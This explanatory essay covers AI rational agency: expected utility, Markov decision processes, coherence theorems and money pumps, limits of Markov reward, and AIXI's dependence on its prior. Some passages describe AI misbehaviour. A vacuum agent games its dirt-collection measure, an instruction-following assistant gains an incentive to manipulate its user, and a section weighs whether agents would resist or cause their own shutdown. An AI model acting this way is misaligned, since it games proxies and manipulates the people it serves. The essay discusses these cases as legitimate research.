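# What it means for an AI agent to act rationally: limited computation, proxy objectives and other agents

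## The standard model of a rational agent

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists usually call an agent *rational* when it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The idea is much older than computers, and AI researchers adopted it early as their working definition of intelligence.

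In this literature, an *agent* is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever it interacts with. The definition is deliberately broad. Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* applies it to people, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), extends it even to a clock, which observes nothing but still mostly does the right thing. Russell and Norvig treat the word as a tool for analysing systems, so there is little point in arguing over whether a clock is *really* an agent.

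In everyday English an agent acts for somebody else. The technical term doesn't imply this, so the person or organisation an agent acts for has a separate name, the *principal*. The word comes from economics, where the standard example is an employer who has to get an employee to work in the employer's interest.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history of observations. One can picture it as a table with a row for each history. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for a chess-playing agent would have about 35^100 rows, so in practice an agent runs a compact program that computes the row for a history only when that history occurs.

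### Expected utility

For example, a factory owner, the principal, might use a software purchasing agent to order parts. Two suppliers have made offers. Parts from the reliable supplier would be worth 100 to the owner and arrive with probability 0.9. Parts from the risky supplier would be worth 160, perhaps because they are much cheaper, and arrive with probability 0.6. An order that never arrives is worth 0.

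The general formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives it, runs over all the outcomes *o* that an action *a* might have:

EU(a) = Σₒ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

Here Pₐ(o) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 for the reliable supplier and 0.6 × 160 + 0.4 × 0 = 96 for the risky one. The agent therefore orders from the risky supplier, despite a 40% chance of ending up with nothing.

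By this standard, an agent whose action turns out badly has not necessarily made a mistake. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that fell off an airliner at 33,000 feet. Crossing was rational because nothing he could have observed would have warned him about the door. Rationality depends on what an agent can expect from the evidence it has. To always pick the action that turns out best, it would have to know the future.

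Utility also differs from money. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, at even odds. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, yet a pauper would be foolish to pay 9,000 for the ticket, while a rich man might sensibly do so, because losing 9,000 ducats would hurt the pauper far more.

The sizes of the values assigned to outcomes matter as well as their order. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected value, 5 to 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. So an agent needs to know how much better its principal considers one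 outcome than another, as well as which is better.

### Decisions in sequence

Real agents choose repeatedly, and an early choice can change what is possible later. The usual mathematical model for this is the *Markov decision process*. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards) sets it out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical *reward* and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. This condition, the Markov property, requires the description of the state to include everything about the past that still affects the future. A policy can then depend on the current state alone.

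The agent's aim is to maximise the expected *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0 maximizes only the next reward, and later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when there is no last step. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

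Now let the purchasing agent order every month, and suppose that a missed delivery leaves the factory idle for the whole of the following month, with no order and no reward. There are two states, running and idle. Write V for the expected return from a running factory when the agent always uses the reliable supplier. This month brings 90 on average. With probability 0.9 the factory is running again next month, and with probability 0.1 it is running again only the month after that. So

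V = 90 + 0.9γV + 0.1γ²V

With γ = 0.9 this gives V ≈ 826. The same equation for the risky supplier, V = 96 + 0.6γV + 0.4γ²V, gives about 706. The ranking has flipped, although neither supplier has changed. The risky supplier is still better if γ is below about 0.23, which means that next month counts for very little.

In this model, the reward alone defines the agent's goal. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that anything people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward, but they warn that the rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take pieces and lose the game.

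### How the standard came into AI

Russell traces the standard model back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not about ends. Antoine Arnauld added probability in 1662, and Bernoulli added utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern based the theory on axioms. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

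Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with gambles whose odds are objective chances, as with dice. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage let the probabilities be the agent's own degrees of belief. Savage's version is the one that matters for a purchasing agent, because a probability such as 0.6 for a supplier is somebody's estimate.

Early AI did not adopt all of this. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, write that John McCarthy proposed a purely logical definition in 1958: an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. This definition works for puzzles, but it would leave the purchasing agent with nothing to do, since neither supplier guarantees delivery. By Russell's account, the field gave up in the 1980s on the idea that a machine could know the world or the effects of its actions with certainty, and adopted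 probability.

Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook defined the ideal rational agent as one that, for every sequence of observations, takes the action it can expect to do best on its performance measure, given those observations and its built-in knowledge. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives a shorter definition, in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. He calls this the *standard model* and finds the same scheme in control theory (minimise a cost), statistics (minimise a loss), operations research (maximise a sum of rewards) and economics. He also thinks it is a mistake, for a reason that depends on what "rational" means.

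### Three meanings of "rational"

Writers on this subject use the word for at least three different things and often slide from one to another.

The weakest standard of rationality is consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* describes a "minimal account of rationality", which concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together, not whether its desires are appropriate or its beliefs reasonable. A purchasing agent that consistently prefers suppliers whose names come late in the alphabet meets this standard. So does one that still puts the risky supplier's chance of delivering at 0.99 after a year of missed orders, provided that its other beliefs are consistent with that estimate.

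In a more demanding, instrumental sense, an agent is rational if it chooses good means to a given end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of rationality in this sense. If choosing good means includes making proper use of the evidence, as it does for Russell and Norvig, the agent that clings to its 0.99 is not rational. Nor would it be if it could easily have asked for a supplier's delivery record but didn't. Russell and Norvig make the same point about a pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking. Not having seen the truck doesn't make his action rational, because a rational agent would have looked. The alphabet agent still counts as rational because it pursues its end well, even though the end is silly.

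The factory's owner has a different concern, which is whether the results are good for the owner. *True utility* is the function that ranks outcomes as the principal would after full consideration. It is usually too complex for anyone to write down. A *proxy* is the objective the agent receives, and it tracks true utility only in part. Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum-cleaning agent whose performance measure is the amount of dirt it picks up. A clever agent will bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up again. Its preferences are consistent and it chooses its means very well, but the owner of the floor is no better off.

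Russell argues that the instrumental meaning causes less trouble among people, because people are entitled to pursue their own objectives. A machine has no objectives until somebody supplies them. This also limits the comparison with an employer and an employee, since an employee may slack out of self-interest, but the vacuum cleaner has no interests of its own and the whole problem lies in the objective its designer wrote down. Russell proposes calling machines beneficial to the extent that we can expect them to achieve *our* objectives, instead of judging them by how well they achieve *theirs*.

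That seems right as an account of what people want from a machine. The instrumental meaning is still useful, because an agent that has the right goal but pursues it ineffectively would not help its owner either.

### What the standard takes as given

Comparing 90 with 96 took one line of arithmetic only because the example assumed so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational chooser of economics as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to solve the resulting optimisation problem. For an AI agent, it helps to divide the assumptions into a complete objective, a usable model of the environment, enough computation, and a way to predict other agents. Any of these assumptions can fail for the purchasing agent.

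In the single-order example, the owner told the agent what the parts are worth but gave no value for a missed delivery, so the agent counted it as 0. If the true value is −20, the two suppliers tie at 88. If it is −50, the reliable supplier wins by 85 to 76, but the agent still orders from the other one, even though its calculations are correct. A longer list of values would not obviously solve the problem. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a self-driving car whose objective is to reach the destination safely. Every road carries some risk, so a car with a strict goal of safety would stay in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk a faster journey is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger inside, and these questions are difficult to answer in advance. Chess avoids the problem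 because the objective is part of the game. In a laboratory, one can also reset the system, correct the objective and try again, but a car on a public road may do damage before its objective is corrected.

The model of the environment can also be wrong. If the 0.6 comes from six deliveries in ten past orders, one more failure among those ten would have lowered it to 0.5 and the expected utility to 80, making the reliable supplier the better choice. Data from more orders would improve the estimate, but it would not help with a possibility that the model leaves out, such as the closure of a port. Russell and Norvig give the example of the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody takes the ball away en route, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance, because evolution built in the assumption that the ball would be there.

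An agent choosing between two suppliers needs little computation. But if it must buy 40 parts, with five possible suppliers for each and bulk discounts that tie the choices together, there are 5^40 combinations, or about 9 × 10^27. Any offer would expire before the agent could search them all. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing takes time.

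Other agents create a different problem, because their actions can depend on what the purchasing agent does or on what they expect it to do. Suppose a rival factory runs the same software, and the risky supplier's chance of delivering falls to 0.5 when both factories order from it. The purchasing agent should choose the reliable supplier if the rival orders from the risky one (an expected value of 90 against 80), and the risky supplier otherwise (96 against 90). The rival faces the same choice, so neither agent can determine the probability of delivery without first working out what the other will do. If the risky supplier knows the agent's rule, it can also raise its price until its parts are worth just over 150 to the owner. Their expected value is then just over 0.6 × 150 = 90, so the agent still orders from the risky supplier, but the supplier gets nearly all the advantage of its better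 offer.

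## From consistent preferences to a utility function

The purchasing agent could compare 90 with 96 because its owner had supplied the numbers 100 and 160. Most people could not put such numbers on outcomes, but they can usually say which of two options they prefer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these preferences are enough to derive the numbers, as long as they satisfy four consistency conditions. Much of the case for treating rational agents as maximisers of expected utility rests on their theorem. A well-known prediction about advanced AI also rests on it, but the theorem supports that prediction less than many writers have assumed.

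### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences among *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An order with the risky supplier, for example, is a lottery that gives cheap parts with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the four conditions, or axioms. In plain words, they are:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
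- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of Z is small enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when the chance of X is small enough.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead. For example, a strike that is equally likely to stop either supplier's order should not change which supplier it prefers.

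An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery exactly as the agent does.

We can measure the purchasing agent's utilities from its choices alone. We assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome, cheap parts from the risky supplier, and 0 to the worst, no delivery. We then offer the agent a choice between the reliable supplier's parts for certain and a ticket that yields the cheap parts with probability p and otherwise no delivery. The agent takes the ticket when p is close to 1 and the certain parts when p is close to 0. At some value in between, say 0.625, it is indifferent, and that value is the utility of the reliable supplier's parts.

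By independence, the agent can replace those parts with the ticket wherever they occur. A 0.9 chance of the reliable supplier's parts is as good as a 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.5625 chance of the cheap ones. The risky supplier offers a 0.6 chance of the cheap ones, so the agent prefers it. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome. Multiplying the two chances by 160 gives the 90 and 96 of the original example.

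The choice of 160 was arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, U′ = aU + b with a > 0, never changes which lottery has the higher expected utility. If the three outcomes are worth 210, 330 and 10 instead of 100, 160 and 0, the reliable supplier has an expected utility of 190 and the risky one 202, so the agent still prefers the risky one. No other kind of change preserves all the agent's preferences. Taking square roots of the original utilities, for instance, keeps the outcomes in the same order but gives the reliable supplier the higher expected utility, 9 to about 7.6. The utility function is therefore called *unique up to positive affine transformation*. Temperature scales work the same way: calling 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10 is meaningless, but one can compare the sizes of two temperature differences.

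An agent counts as a utility maximiser under the theorem if its preferences meet the conditions, even if it never represents or calculates a utility.

### Paying to go in circles

The theorem also gives no reason why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual reason is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers part A to part B, B to C, and C to A, strongly enough to pay €5 for each swap. It holds A. A trader swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges €5 each time. The agent holds A again but is €15 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Economists and philosophers call such a scheme a *money pump*.

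An agent that looks ahead could escape this trader by keeping C after the first swap, since it can see that further trading leads back to A. Gustafsson (2022) therefore sets a stricter test in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

Cyclic preferences fail this test too. Suppose the trader announces three offers to an agent that holds A, and will leave for good once the agent accepts one. The first offer is to pay €5 to keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards, and a strict preference determines each choice. It would accept the third offer because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and since it prefers B to C, it would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave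 it with B, and it prefers A to B even after paying €5. So it pays €5 to keep a part that it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

AI safety researchers have used cases like this to predict that sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Thornley traces this prediction to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The argument starts from "coherence theorems", supposed proofs that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose *dominated* strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. It then assumes that sufficiently advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies. If this argument worked, people could predict something important about machines that nobody has built yet.

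Thornley replies that there are no such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losing trades. The *Dutch book* arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does deal with dominated policies, but its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments, the money pumps, rest on assumptions about how agents choose, and Thornley thinks these assumptions fail in the argument for completeness.

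### Agents that decline to compare

An agent violates completeness if it has a *preferential gap* between two options, meaning that it doesn't prefer either one and doesn't regard them as equally good. Completeness can seem too obvious to need an argument because an agent offered X or Y has to do something, and if it doesn't reliably pick one, it seems natural to call it indifferent. A small bonus shows the difference between indifference and a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh. In Thornley's contrasting example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still not prefer either after a dollar is added to one of them.

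The purchasing agent could easily have gaps in its preferences. Suppose the owner cares about price and about working conditions at the supplier, but has said only that price should get between 30% and 70% of the weight. Contract A scores 10 on price and 4 on conditions, and contract B scores 6 and 8. A wins by 8.2 to 6.6 if price has a weight of 0.7, but B wins by 7.4 to 5.8 if price has a weight of 0.3. If the agent prefers one contract to another only when it scores higher under every permitted weight, it has no preference between A and B. It also has no preference between B and A⁻, a slightly more expensive version of A that scores 9 and 4, although it does prefer A to A⁻.

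This agent still has a mathematical description. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces the single expected utility with a convex set of expected utilities. The owner's range of weights does the same here.

The corresponding money pump, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, goes from A to B to A⁻. The agent may accept the first swap because it doesn't prefer A to B, and the second because it doesn't prefer B to A⁻. It then holds a contract plainly worse than the one it started with. But this time its preferences don't compel it to swap, since it could have kept A or stopped at B without choosing anything it likes less.

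Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B then refuses A⁻ and stays with B. The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent gives up X for a later choice between Y and Z, and Y is worse than X. The policy rules out Y, which would force the agent to act against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up X for two worse options.

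If this is right, it also weakens Gustafsson's case for the other three axioms, because his money pumps for them all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences still has to avoid cycles of strict preference, but that is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a set of theorems based on this idea. An agent following Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, identifies the acceptable plans among those still open to it, then picks any that was not strictly beaten earlier by another of these plans. Such an agent is never forced to accept a sure loss and never ends up with one through an arbitrary choice. The result also holds for agents that reason backwards under uncertainty.

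Petersen doesn't need full transitivity either, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, had already argued that rationality requires no more than this. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, starts from a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari, and also concludes that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

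### Would the agent do better by filling the gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, think that agents with gaps in their preferences still miss out on outcomes they would prefer. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both like the new one better. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both would be glad to end up with pepperoni.

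A contract can fix this. Suppose that over many evenings they expect 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John gives up his veto on the first swap, and David gives up his on the second with probability one half. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the pair end up with 20 more pepperoni pizzas, 20 fewer mushroom and the same number of anchovy. Whether or not David keeps his veto, some gaps in their joint preferences close. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with gaps of this kind has a reason to commit to more complete preferences, until it maximises a utility function.

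They call the argument intuitive rather than rigorous. It assumes, for example, that John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. In the comments on the post, Thornley objects that the veto rule is to blame. An agent could instead compare whole sequences of trades, rule out any sequence that is worse than another by some of its utility functions and better by none, and choose freely among the rest. If it foresaw both swaps, it would make at least the first, because keeping mushroom is worse than ending with pepperoni by both utility functions. It might then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, but it would not need a contract to give up mushroom.

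Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which trades they will get. Thornley responds that they can assign probabilities to later offers, as any planner must. If the pepperoni offer has probability 0.5 and the agent would accept it, then swapping mushroom for anchovy amounts to a lottery with equal chances of pepperoni and anchovy. The agent may or may not prefer this lottery to mushroom, but neither choice is dominated.

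A related dispute is whether an agent's preferences remain incomplete once it has chosen a plan. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth argues that an agent following Petersen's rule still completes its preferences, but does so at the start, when it picks a plan, and from then on behaves as if they were complete. Petersen gives the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, since it might choose the water if it faced the same choice again.

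The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use gaps as a safety feature. An agent with no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late would have no reason to use resources to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Wentworth says that for this purpose the agent's behavior matters, regardless of which plans it would have found acceptable beforehand. Petersen agrees that gaps alone are not enough, and points out that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements for the agent.

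Wentworth and Lorell give a reason why a far-sighted designer, or a training process, might fill the gaps in the preferences of an agent that cannot plan ahead. Thornley accepts that this could happen, and that an agent with gaps might not mind having them filled. But none of this shows that such an agent is guaranteed to suffer a loss, which the coherence argument requires.

### Must a capable agent avoid exploitation?

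*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that advanced AI might remain vulnerable even to a money pump that works. It draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who compares the benefits of immunity with its drawbacks.

One reason to expect AI agents to be immune to money pumps is that developers work to make them capable. Developers try to fix faults, keep the best versions, and may use AI to improve the next generation. An agent that gives away money for nothing is less capable than it could be, so this pressure should tend to remove the fault. For example, when reinforcement learning scores an agent on later outcomes, the agent scores worse if it pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started than if it doesn't trade.

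Bales accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it is enough to make agents satisfy all the axioms. He notes that nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10%, 0.01% or smaller. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a lower risk in return for its penny.

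Immunity to money pumps also benefits an agent only if someone would try to run one. That person would have to know the agent's preferences, control the relevant goods and want to take advantage. They could also use fraud, threats or better information, which work just as well against an agent that satisfies every axiom. The effort spent on perfect consistency could have gone into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better. Exact maximisation can also take more computation than any agent has.

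An agent with cyclic preferences may have a reason to keep the cycle when it builds its own successor. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of those preferences. A successor that prefers A to C, for example, might pay to exchange C for A, even though the first agent prefers C.

Bales also points to company boards, which decide by majority vote even though their companies face fierce competition. Suppose a board has three directors. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be consistent, yet the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies evidently survive this, either because exploitation is rare or because the advantages of voting outweigh the losses from it.

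Bales ends with the weaker prediction that development will push AI systems towards approximate consistency, especially in situations they meet often and where others could really exploit them. That seems about right, because competitive pressure comes from losses that actually occur, whereas the axioms cover every possible set of offers. In any case, researchers can measure how consistent today's language models are.

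### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that even if advanced AI satisfied all four axioms, this alone would tell us almost nothing about what it would do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its twitching is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what it does and 0 to anything else. More generally, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could value that history above every other (AI Impacts, 2021).

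This trick can even make the victim of a money pump seem rational. The agent that went from A to C to B and back to A seemed irrational because we assumed that having A at the end was the same outcome as having A at the start. If it wanted A first, then C, then B, then A again, its preferences contain no cycle and it got what it paid for. People who buy a return ticket also pay to end up where they started. So we can conclude from a money pump that an agent's preferences are inconsistent only if we already know which differences between outcomes the agent cares about.

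In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Training may provide such a connection, because a developer who rewards a system for delivering parts and penalises it for wasting money is unlikely to end up with one that values pointless trades for their own sake. It therefore seems reasonable to expect such systems to care mostly about results.

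But this expectation comes from a fact about training, and the axioms contribute little to it. Bales similarly argues that expected utility becomes informative once we have an independent reason to narrow down the utility functions, for example from studying how present systems learn, or from an argument that capable agents will tend to have simple goals.

### Can a reward express every goal?

Reinforcement learning allows far fewer utility functions, because it requires the value of a history to be a discounted sum of rewards that each depend only on what happens at one step. If Sutton and Barto's hypothesis is right, this restriction excludes no goal that people might have. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton went further and proposed that maximising reward could produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence.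 Their proposal concerns what an agent would learn. It is a separate, mathematical fact that rewards cannot express every goal.

For example, suppose the factory needs parts in two successive months, and the parts must match. The owner wants both orders to go to the same supplier and doesn't care which. To keep things simple, assume that every order arrives, so that the factory is in the same state each month. Let r be the reward for ordering from the reliable supplier and s the reward for ordering from the risky one. Ordering twice from the reliable supplier must beat switching from reliable to risky:

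r + γr > r + γs, so r > s.

Ordering twice from the risky supplier must beat switching the other way:

s + γs > s + γr, so s > r.

They cannot both be true, so no Markov reward captures the task. Yet the owner's preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since one can assign a utility of 1 to matching orders and 0 to the rest. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture, whether a task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories.

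In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out what a goal needs in addition to the four axioms. The formula for the return suggests that when two possible futures follow the same first step, that step must not reverse which future is better, because adding it only multiplies the difference between their returns by γ. The owner's goal breaks this condition, because an order with one supplier this month makes that supplier the better choice next month.

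Including last month's supplier in the state description would solve the problem, because the agent could then receive a reward for choosing that supplier again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list a more general remedy, *reward machines*, which track what has happened so far and set the reward accordingly. Both remedies require the designer to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

Combining objectives can cause the same difficulty. Suppose the owner discounts profit by a factor of 0.5 a month and reputation by a factor of 0.9. After five months, reputation's weight relative to profit has grown by a factor of (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19, so the reward would have to depend on the date. Silviu Pitis proved in 2023 that, under some natural conditions, no Markov reward can combine objectives with different discount rates. The same year, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that Markov rewards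 cannot express most tasks with several objectives, most attitudes to risk, or most requirements about what an agent must remain *able* to do.

Making the reward depend on more things can create new problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show this for an assistant whose reward depends on the user's current instruction as well as on the state of the world, so that it will pursue whatever the user has asked for. If the assistant maximises the sum of its rewards over time, it also has an incentive to influence the user to give instructions that are easy to satisfy. A purchasing agent of this kind might persuade its owner to order only parts that are always in stock.

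They propose leaving the agent's preferences incomplete on purpose. The agent would rank the ways of carrying out a given series of instructions but have no preference between one series and another, so it would have no reason to influence what its owner asks for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it remains unclear how to build such an agent at scale. They ultimately want AI systems to follow norms suited to the systems' role instead of anyone's preferences.

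## Acting well in an environment the agent does not know

Even an agent with a complete objective needs some idea of what its actions will lead to. Leonard Savage, whose version of expected utility theory uses the agent's own degrees of belief, thought this requirement limits where the theory applies. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he distinguished *small worlds*, where an agent can list every relevant state and consequence, from the large world people live in.

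Savage's best-known example of a small world is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With three actions and two possible states of the egg, the cook has only six consequences to compare. Planning a whole life like this would require comparing every possible policy in every possible state of the world. Savage called that ridiculous, and thought even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to plan this way.

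The purchasing agent's choice between two suppliers was also a small world. The most ambitious way to prepare an agent for the large world is to give it a list of possible worlds that includes every one a computer could simulate.

### AIXI: considering every computable environment

Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent, AIXI, in 2000. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. It acts for m steps in all and now has to choose action aₖ. Let U be a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, and let ℓ(q) be the length of program q in bits. Every possible sequence of observations and rewards gets a weight:

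w(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

AIXI then chooses

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Each maximum is over one of the actions aₖ to aₘ, and the sum after it is over the observations and rewards that could follow that action.

Each program q is a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to the agent. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that do not reproduce all of the agent's observations so far, as Hutter's review *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains. Hutter's original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, introduces a program's weight as the probability of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each additional bit halves this weight, so simple hypotheses start with more weight than complicated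 ones.

Suppose a supplier has delivered nine orders out of nine. A 10-bit program predicts that it will always deliver, and a 15-bit program predicts nine deliveries and then none. Both fit the evidence, but the shorter one has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the agent would assign probability 32/33 to a tenth delivery. If that delivery failed, the agent would rule out the shorter program and give the longer one all the weight.

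The rest of the formula is ordinary expected utility, with total future reward as the utility and the weights in place of probabilities. The formula alternates maxima and sums because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then, so the agent has to reason backwards from the last step.

Nobody can build this agent. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without producing any output. Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all the programs that do this, so no computer can work out the weights exactly. Running more programs for longer improves the estimates, but one never knows how far off they still are.

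Hutter nevertheless claims in his review that AIXI is a complete theory of rational action. Bayesian statistics gives a rule for updating a prior (the probabilities people start with) but not for choosing one, whereas he says AIXI is "completely and essentially uniquely defined". If he were right, there would be one objective standard for judging how well any agent acts, even if no agent could meet it.

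### The choice of machine

The formula does not specify which universal machine to use. A program that is short on one machine can be long on another, so the prior depends on the choice.

The choice of universal machine matters little for prediction in the long run. One universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing machines changes the number of wrong predictions on any computable sequence of bits only by a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice is therefore a problem only for short sequences, and that putting existing scientific knowledge in front of any sequence makes it long.

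*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) replies that this defence works only for the exact Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable. Computable approximations do not always converge with more data. One therefore cannot have a usable prior whose arbitrary features fade away.

An agent also has the problem that it sees only what follows from the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this difference to show that AIXI's behaviour can depend indefinitely on its prior.

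### A prior that prevents learning

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, however foolish, such as always ordering from supplier A. They then construct an environment that behaves as an ordinary AIXI would expect for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent deviates even once, it enters what they call hell, where its reward is 0 forever.

A program can simulate this environment, because it only has to check whether the agent's last action was the one the policy prescribes, so the environment is already on AIXI's list. A prior is universal if it gives some positive probability to every computable environment. A universal prior can therefore give this environment nearly all the probability and divide the rest among the others. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*.

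Suppose the agent gives the hell environment a probability of about 99%. It orders from A for ten years and learns a lot about A. But the hell environment and the ordinary view predict the same results as long as the agent orders only from A, so nothing it observes can change that probability.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's expected reward from ordering from B is at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. It will stay with A as long as it expects A to bring in more than 0.01 on average, even if B would really bring in 0.9.

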